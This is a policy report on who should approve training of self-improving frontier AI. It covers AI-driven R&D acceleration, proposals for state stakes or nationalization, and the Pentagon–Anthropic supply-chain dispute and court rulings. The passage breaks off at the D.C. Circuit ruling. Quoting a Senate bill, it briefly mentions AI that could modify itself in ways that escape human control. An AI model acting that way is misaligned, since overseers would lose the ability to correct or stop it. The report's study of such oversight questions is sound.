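# Executive control over the approval of self-improving AI, and the risk of a state monopoly

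## What is being approved, and who decides now

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and each keeps training stronger models. AI systems now do a growing share of that work. If that share grows large enough, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which each model does much of the work of building a more capable one. Approval authority is the power to permit, delay or forbid a training run or the release of a finished model.

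Proposals differ on who should hold that authority. Companies hold most of it today. One alternative is to give it to the executive branch, the part of government that carries out the law, which includes the president or prime minister, the ministries, the armed forces and the agencies. An executive that alone decided who may build or use the strongest AI would have a monopoly over it, and critics fear that a leader could use that monopoly to stay in office unlawfully. The question is most pressing in the United States, where most leading developers work.

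### How developers build a successor model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes this as training a compressor, because a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own models, this stage is where a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

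In both stages, researchers first test ideas in smaller runs, keep what works, and only then commit to a large run. The company must divide a limited stock of chips between experiments, the main run and serving its customers, and whoever decides that split also decides how soon the next model arrives.

Someone with authority over AI development could approve or refuse the next step at several points. The first is the start of a large training run. Once a model exists, its developer decides whether staff may use it inside the company, and then whether it may do research on its own successor. That last permission allows self-improvement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period at that step. The company is trying a 14-day version. Release to customers usually comes last.

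The power to approve a model's release is different from the power to approve its training. An official who controls release decides what the public, foreign buyers and rival firms can use, but the company can still use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help train the next one. To restrict that work, the official would need control over training or internal use.

Control over training also has a boundary problem, because a rule must specify which training it covers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After pretraining, they were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An authority that looked only at pretraining would have seen almost no difference between them. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning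 that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would let them spend the waiting time on better training methods.

### How much of the work AI already does

OpenAI has published the most direct record of the pace of pretraining. In November 2026 Pachocki released the "log-perplexity" of the company's base models, that is, of models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in a test text and average the results:

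log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it), summed over N tokens.

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of 0.9 would score 0.11.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself is the exponential of this score, so its yearly decline went from roughly 2% to roughly 14%.

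The steeper line is based on less than a year of models, and the test text came entirely from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI concedes that the sample is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Even if the acceleration is real, the curve does not identify its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests how it could have happened without AI doing any of the research. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and then trained on computing power it already had. This fits the dates well enough that AI's contribution cannot be determined from the loss record alone.

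Evidence on the cause has to come from inside a developer, and METR obtained some. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal performance data, computing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the case on trust.

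Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A government that reviewed only released models would have learned of the change late.

There is also a serious rival reading of this evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous running page of short posts, responds to METR's report by pointing to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, and the post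 suggests this may be the same one-off gain arriving a year later. METR's 80% figure directly counters this reading, but it is tentative and based on largely secret data.

Controlled tests avoid some of these difficulties by isolating one research skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments. The model received a fixed research problem, designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every trial, did the programming. The standard for each of the eight tasks was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached that standard with 2.3 times less experimental computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before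 then. Progress in the quality of the final result has not sped up, and its doubling time is still 14.6 months.

Models did much worse on a test of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The test used only one target technique, so it is a weak basis for a general conclusion, but it measures something that *TasteVal* leaves out, because *TasteVal* supplies the problem in advance.

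Models are also weaker judges of safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the paper estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Together, the results suggest that AI speeds up research programmes set by people, by a great deal at some companies, while people still supply many of the new ideas and much of the judgement about risk.

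### Why approval is a chokepoint

Approval matters more because very few firms can train a frontier model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that by mid-2026 five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI) had joined a voluntary testing arrangement with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Those five include most of the American companies at the frontier. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which keeps newcomers out. Runs of that size need large clusters of specialised chips, often in the data centres of a few cloud providers, and the companies depend on government for building permits and electric power. An official who wants to stop a run can therefore easily identify whom to approach.

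The third reason is that gains compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a cycle in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and the added effort produces a still more capable model. A delayed developer therefore loses both the progress it would have made and the help the missing model would have given to the next one. If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month delay loses what used to be a year's progress. By delaying one company and letting another continue, the authority can choose which one leads.

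It is still unclear how strongly gains compound. Davidson reads METR's findings as strong evidence for the first step, since modest gains in capability have lately brought large gains in research labour. He sees them as only slight evidence for the second, because researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage of chips could slow the cycle however much AI labour is available. That would weaken the case for an explosive acceleration, but the chokepoint would be no weaker, because the person who allocates chips would matter even more.

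Two facts weaken the executive's control over approval. First, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. A legal threshold defined by computing power would therefore have to fall to about a ninth of its original level after two years to keep covering equally capable models. Second, an American authority can bind only developers within its reach. The Cairo Review argues that each extension of Washington's leverage makes openly available models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to users elsewhere.

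### Who decides now

The companies mostly decide, under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. These frameworks define levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level requires, and both OpenAI and Anthropic count AI research among the dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", which its 2025 text defined as two years of progress, at the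 average rate from 2018 to 2024, in one year.

Companies use their own judgement to apply such thresholds to themselves. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic's report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again accepts that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded that Anthropic appears to have passed "dramatic acceleration" as well. Outside reviewers can dispute a company's reading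 of its own rules, but they have no power to stop a run.

The US government has so far dealt with access, testing and release. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety results and large computing clusters. This informed officials about training but gave them no right to refuse it. President Trump's June 2026 order rejected licensing and created a voluntary 30-day process for giving officials access before release. None of the US interventions described in The Cairo Review article, including that month's temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5, blocked a training run. The article expects the government to control some deployments and gain access to training runs later, if tensions grow.

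Such control could come from different parts of the state. In the United States, Congress writes the laws and approves spending, the president and the agencies carry the laws out, and the courts decide whether either has exceeded its powers. In parliamentary systems, the legislature and the executive are more closely tied because the cabinet depends on a legislative majority, but the cabinet does not control the courts or the opposition. State control could therefore mean a statute with published criteria, an agency that applies them and a judge who hears appeals, while executive control could mean that one officeholder permits or forbids a run on grounds that nobody else may examine. The executive can act fastest and has the intelligence services to inform it, which is the usual argument for giving it the power. But it also commands the army and the police, and its head has the most to gain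 from staying in office. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision in the Fable 5 dispute among themselves, without involving Congress or a court.

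## Proposals for state ownership or a single government project

Government ownership is one way to settle who decides whether to train self-improving AI. Proposals range from a small shareholding in each leading developer to outright seizure of the companies. Between these are state direction of private firms, a consortium of governments and companies, and a single national project. Each would give the government a different degree of control over training decisions. The size of a stake is a poor guide to that control, because a contract can attach a veto to a single share or leave a large holding without votes.

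### The Manhattan Project model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government project to a wide audience in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Project", he predicted that the US government would take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, much as it had built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. He argued that no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies and that no private executive should command it. He expected an arrangement looser than state ownership, in which the leading labs and cloud companies would nominally volunteer for an effort directed by the national security agencies.

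Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). AGI means AI that can compete with people in every intellectual field. The commission wanted the government to work through long-term contracts with private companies, so its comparison with the Manhattan Project was more about urgency and funding than ownership.

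On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. One of the programme's eight tasks would be to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The programme would study nationalization, but the bill would not give anyone the power to carry it out.

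The bill's immediate effect would be on release. A developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to join the programme and hand over code, training data or the model on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would owe at least $1 million a day. But the right to deploy depends on taking part, not on the test results, and "deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody. Like other controls on release, the bill would therefore leave a cooperative company free to begin its next training run, whatever the testers found.

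The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and in June 2026 the bill tracker LegisLetter still listed that referral as the latest action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026, according to Axios's *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The Cairo Review reports that her draft contains the same phrase about nationalization. It would direct the Department of Energy to study the question, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026).

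### Shares, votes and board seats

In June 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pitched a government stake to officials in private. By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give US sovereign funds 5% of its equity, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) cites in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. Most recently, in a TIME interview that Stan (2026) summarizes in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Trump said "I might" about taking shares in the labs but ruled out nationalizing them.

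Trump has not said what rights the shares would carry. Ordinarily, a 5% stake carries about 5% of the votes and no veto over training, which managers and directors decide. The terms of the administration's existing stakes vary widely. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. In U.S. Steel, the government holds a "golden share", which gives it special rights. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the administration used this share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government refuse a training run at almost no cost to the Treasury.

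Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed a one-time tax of 50% of an AI company's equity, payable in shares. His office announced the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. According to the bill's official summary, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business.

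The company would pay in newly issued shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, gives the example of a firm with 100 shares, which would issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Because the rule covers every class of share, it would also dilute founders who keep control through stock with extra votes, so a founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%.

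A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list Congress supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. One member would be chosen for expertise in AI safety. The commission would also choose directors for each company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promises the government equal representation on every board. The commission's directors would have to pursue its goals, such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of the company's profits, and shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so.

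The public directors would have half the votes, enough to block a training run that came before the board but not to order one if all the other directors opposed it. That suits Sanders's stated aim of letting the public slow AI down. But corporate boards do not normally vote on individual training runs, so the commission would first have to get each board to reserve that decision for itself. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, since the public directors at every company would have the same goals. Delaying training at all the leading developers at once would be the most useful thing the commission could do to slow a race, but it would expose the commission to a lawsuit for coordinating them.

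The bill has little chance while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Altman met Sanders before its introduction and supported the principle but not the 50% figure, as Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI?*

### Direction without ownership

A government can gain much of an owner's control over a company without buying it, an approach commonly called soft nationalization. The state steers privately owned developers through contracts, security rules, resident inspectors, licences or the appointment of directors, and adds to these controls as its security worries grow. In a precedent from finance, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their shares.

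The Cairo Review expects the United States to move towards state control of AI labs in stages. Once officials had a say over deployments and access to training runs, they would bring parts of a lab's work into classified programmes and direct how it allocates computing capacity. Control over computing capacity could let them decide when the next model arrives without any formal permit. The article names four events that could prompt Washington to take these steps: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough or similar shock. It treats a full takeover as a last resort, partly because the labs are tied up in cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals.

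This kind of control grows through responses to particular crises, so Congress may never vote directly on whether the executive should have it, whereas a shareholding at least has published terms.

### A consortium or a single project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out frontier training together. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Belfield argues that another ten-thousandfold increase by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips, about five gigawatts of electric power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could raise. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, increase its investment as the pilot produced results, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.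 Members would join because the partnership controlled access to scarce chips.

A partnership that had absorbed its rivals would decide whether to start any frontier training run. If the founding agreement gave allied governments real votes, a US president could not approve a run alone. No other proposal here would give anyone outside the United States such a check. But "US-led" could also mean that the largest funder has the last word. The plan depends on frontier training remaining enormously expensive. Belfield concedes that major algorithmic improvements, or methods for training across scattered sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

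A single national project would exclude the allies and leave one government in charge. Proponents often cite the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb programme. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is wise and asks how to make one less dangerous. The main proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The board would vote before and after pretraining, before staff used the new model internally, and before the model gained access to more systems, data or computing power. Each step would need a supermajority, and the technical team would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step was acceptably safe. The board would also set limits on what AI systems could do in automated research.

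Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once. Longer pauses would need approval from progressively more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt. Since the data centre would have no outside network connection, that order would go through a designated person inside the project. The president could therefore stop training but could not start a run that the board opposes, which limits the executive more tightly than anything else in these proposals. That limit would be weak if the president could dismiss board members at will. The board might also approve very little. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks convincing safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible to write before developers are able to train them, and concludes that pauses are likely to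 be necessary.

### Public laboratories and confiscation

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take full ownership of the two companies if investors abandon them. They doubt that either can stay profitable, because a model costs a great deal to train, loses its value within months and competes with free models that are nearly as good. This doubt has some support in OpenAI's own documents, which projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Lichtenberg. But investors had not abandoned either company in June, when both filed to go public amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

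Under this plan, the research side would become national laboratories under congressional oversight, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners. The state would run the laboratories itself, so it would no longer need votes or board seats. Schneier and Sanders would limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. Separating the laboratories from the data centres would also divide the power to train, since whoever directed the research would need chips that someone else controlled. Within the laboratories, though, everyday decisions would fall to the head of a government agency, who normally answers to the president.

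The journalist Spencer Ackerman proposes confiscating AI companies without compensation and without waiting for a market collapse. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty. It proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production for national defence. Confiscation would give the state every vote, board seat and training decision at once. Because the Act's powers belong to the president, approval authority would go to the White House unless Congress created another body to hold it. This is awkward for Ackerman, who also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state.

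### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually measure that compensation by fair market value. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June. At that price, a 5% stake would cost $42.5 billion and a 50% stake $425 billion. Buying the whole company would cost more than four times the $200 billion research and development portfolio that Congress oversees. Senator Sanders estimates that a 50% stake in the companies his bill covers would be worth about $7 trillion, which is 35 times that portfolio.

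Sanders avoids the cost by making the transfer a tax. The legal scholar Ilya Somin replies that taking half the stock of major firms is confiscation, whatever it is called. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites and endorses his argument. The courts might disagree, because they have traditionally left Congress wide freedom to tax, though they would also have to consider that this tax leaves a company no choice but to hand over half its stock.

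A company that voluntarily gives up shares has no claim for compensation, which is one attraction of Altman's 5% proposal. Huddleston and DeHaven question how voluntary such a gift could be when the government also awards the company's contracts, enforces competition law against it and influences whether it can build data centres. They add that the administration has made its existing equity deals without clear authority from Congress.

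The constitutional requirement to compensate owners is the smallest obstacle for Schneier and Sanders, because a government that waits for a crash can buy the companies cheaply. Ackerman's proposal conflicts with it most, since he would pay the owners nothing. The Defense Production Act could not remove the requirement, because a statute cannot override the Constitution. A centralized project might avoid buying companies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the same act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, although lawyers dispute whether this would work. The companies' owners would keep shares worth much less than before. They would probably sue, because US courts sometimes order compensation when a regulation goes too far.

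### Whether one project would be safer

The first argument for consolidation is that it could make AI models harder to steal. RAND, a research institute, defines five levels of security for AI developers, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third, the level likely to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. RAND also found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. With five leading developers, a foreign spy needs to break into only the least secure one, while a single project could concentrate its security at one site.

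That site would also be the most valuable target in the world, because it would hold the best model, the methods for building the next one and researchers from every former rival. One theft could wipe out the entire American lead. Companies can receive government protection without giving up ownership, and Belfield expects them to need help from intelligence agencies at the highest security levels regardless of who owns them. The danger of theft is therefore a good reason for the state to help guard several developers, but much less of a reason to merge them.

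Consolidation would reduce racing inside the United States. Competition pushes companies to relax their precautions, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could apply one set of thresholds without a domestic rival overtaking it. But consolidation could worsen the race with China. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats AI purely as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between a US lab and the government as evidence of containment. A programme whose declared purpose was to reach AGI first, such as the one the commission proposed in 2024, would confirm that suspicion. A president who had launched it on those terms would also find it politically hard to order a pause.

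The time a merger could give safety research depends on how far ahead the leading labs are. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese models only a few months behind them, which leaves little room for long delays. Pooling American chips and researchers might lengthen the lead, but the project's managers could use the extra capacity to go faster instead of delaying for safety research. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson found the effects on security and racing uncertain. They leaned against centralization because it would concentrate power, including by making it easier for a sitting leader to seize power unlawfully.

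A state project could also lose the people it needs. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and accept that some employees will leave. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to computing power, and the same could happen in the United States. Such losses would affect safety as well as speed, because a board cannot judge a safety case without people who understand the model.

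Free-market critics worry mainly about political favouritism. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that a government that shares in companies' profits will end up directing them, as happened with the U.S. Steel plant. Huddleston and DeHaven expect regulators to hesitate before enforcing rules that would lower the value of the government's shares. A 5% stake in OpenAI would give officials a strong reason to hesitate, because delaying a training run would put a $42.5 billion public asset at risk. Trump already talks about the Intel stake in terms of the money it has made. The government could also use its power to choose which developer leads to reward companies that please the White House.

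The same critics predict that state ownership would slow innovation. The R Street Institute points to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes and fares and protected the existing airlines so thoroughly that its own chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, worked to abolish it. The comparison is a fair warning that newcomers could be shut out, but very few companies can afford frontier training even now. Senator Sanders would also disagree that slower progress is a drawback, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. A single project would leave no rival developers to favour. R Street instead objects that officials would control what the strongest models may tell people, with no competing model to check the answers against.

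## Military contracts, supply-chain bans and compelled production

Most of the ownership plans would need new legislation or a great deal of public money. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can pressure a developer without either. It can put conditions in its contracts and exclude a supplier from military work. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can also order a company to serve the government ahead of its other customers. In early 2026 the Pentagon, then a customer of Anthropic, made demands on the company, threatened to use the Act against it and then excluded it from military work. The lawsuits that followed concerned the use of finished models, but the same powers could affect the training of new ones.

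### The Pentagon as customer

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of the two lawsuits, describes the relationship. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic supplied national security users with dedicated models, called Claude Gov, under looser terms than it offers the public. The terms allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and fires on a target by itself. These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical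 means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude was added to a new military AI platform. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all the department's contracts for AI services, which had to allow "any lawful use". Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein reports in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that officials had 180 days to add the clause. A supplier that accepts it cannot forbid any lawful use, and the Pentagon's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful.

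Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without a person in control, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the department did not want weapons operating without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act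 to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

A large buyer can influence training, because a developer that wants the contract will build the model the buyer asks for, but it normally cannot make an unwilling company sell. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Rozenshtein notes reports that other leading developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The Pentagon went further than an ordinary customer because it treated the refusal itself as a danger to national security.

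### Two supply-chain statutes

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with it. The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes.

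Both require an official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in whose conduct counts, what notice the company gets and where it can sue.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
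| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious insertion, data extraction, or other manipulation of an information technology product |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Further safeguard | A report to congressional committees on the less intrusive measures considered | A chance for the company to respond |
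| What it bars | Supplying technology for sensitive national security systems, directly or through a contractor | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts to perform work for it |
| Where the company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither statute gives the Pentagon power over a company's private business. A contractor that builds aircraft for the Air Force could still use Claude to run its payroll, despite Hegseth's announcement. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported his ban on all commercial dealings. Neither law lets an official forbid a training run, either. When the Commerce Department restricted an Anthropic model in June 2026, it relied on its own export-control powers.

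### The ruling against the section 3252 designation

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one for each statute. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation and the two public orders on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August.

The judge held that the statute's definition covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, such as planting malicious code, and not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards that Congress substituted for ordinary notice. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any, including the obvious one of buying from another supplier. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was negotiating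 the contract with Anthropic at the time.

The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that an installed model does not change, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test every replacement. The government did not rebut this evidence, but then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

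The remaining question was motive. In his four-page memorandum, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" through the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal. Within weeks the government was also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Lin concluded that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a hearing before imposing the penalty.

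Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its claim that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using the company's products. She struck down the agencies' actions because they were retaliatory and came without notice. In a future case, a president who documented a security reason and let the company respond would have a better chance of defending a government-wide ban.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the Pentagon's problem. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI model reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to label the company a saboteur.

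### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Pentagon won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

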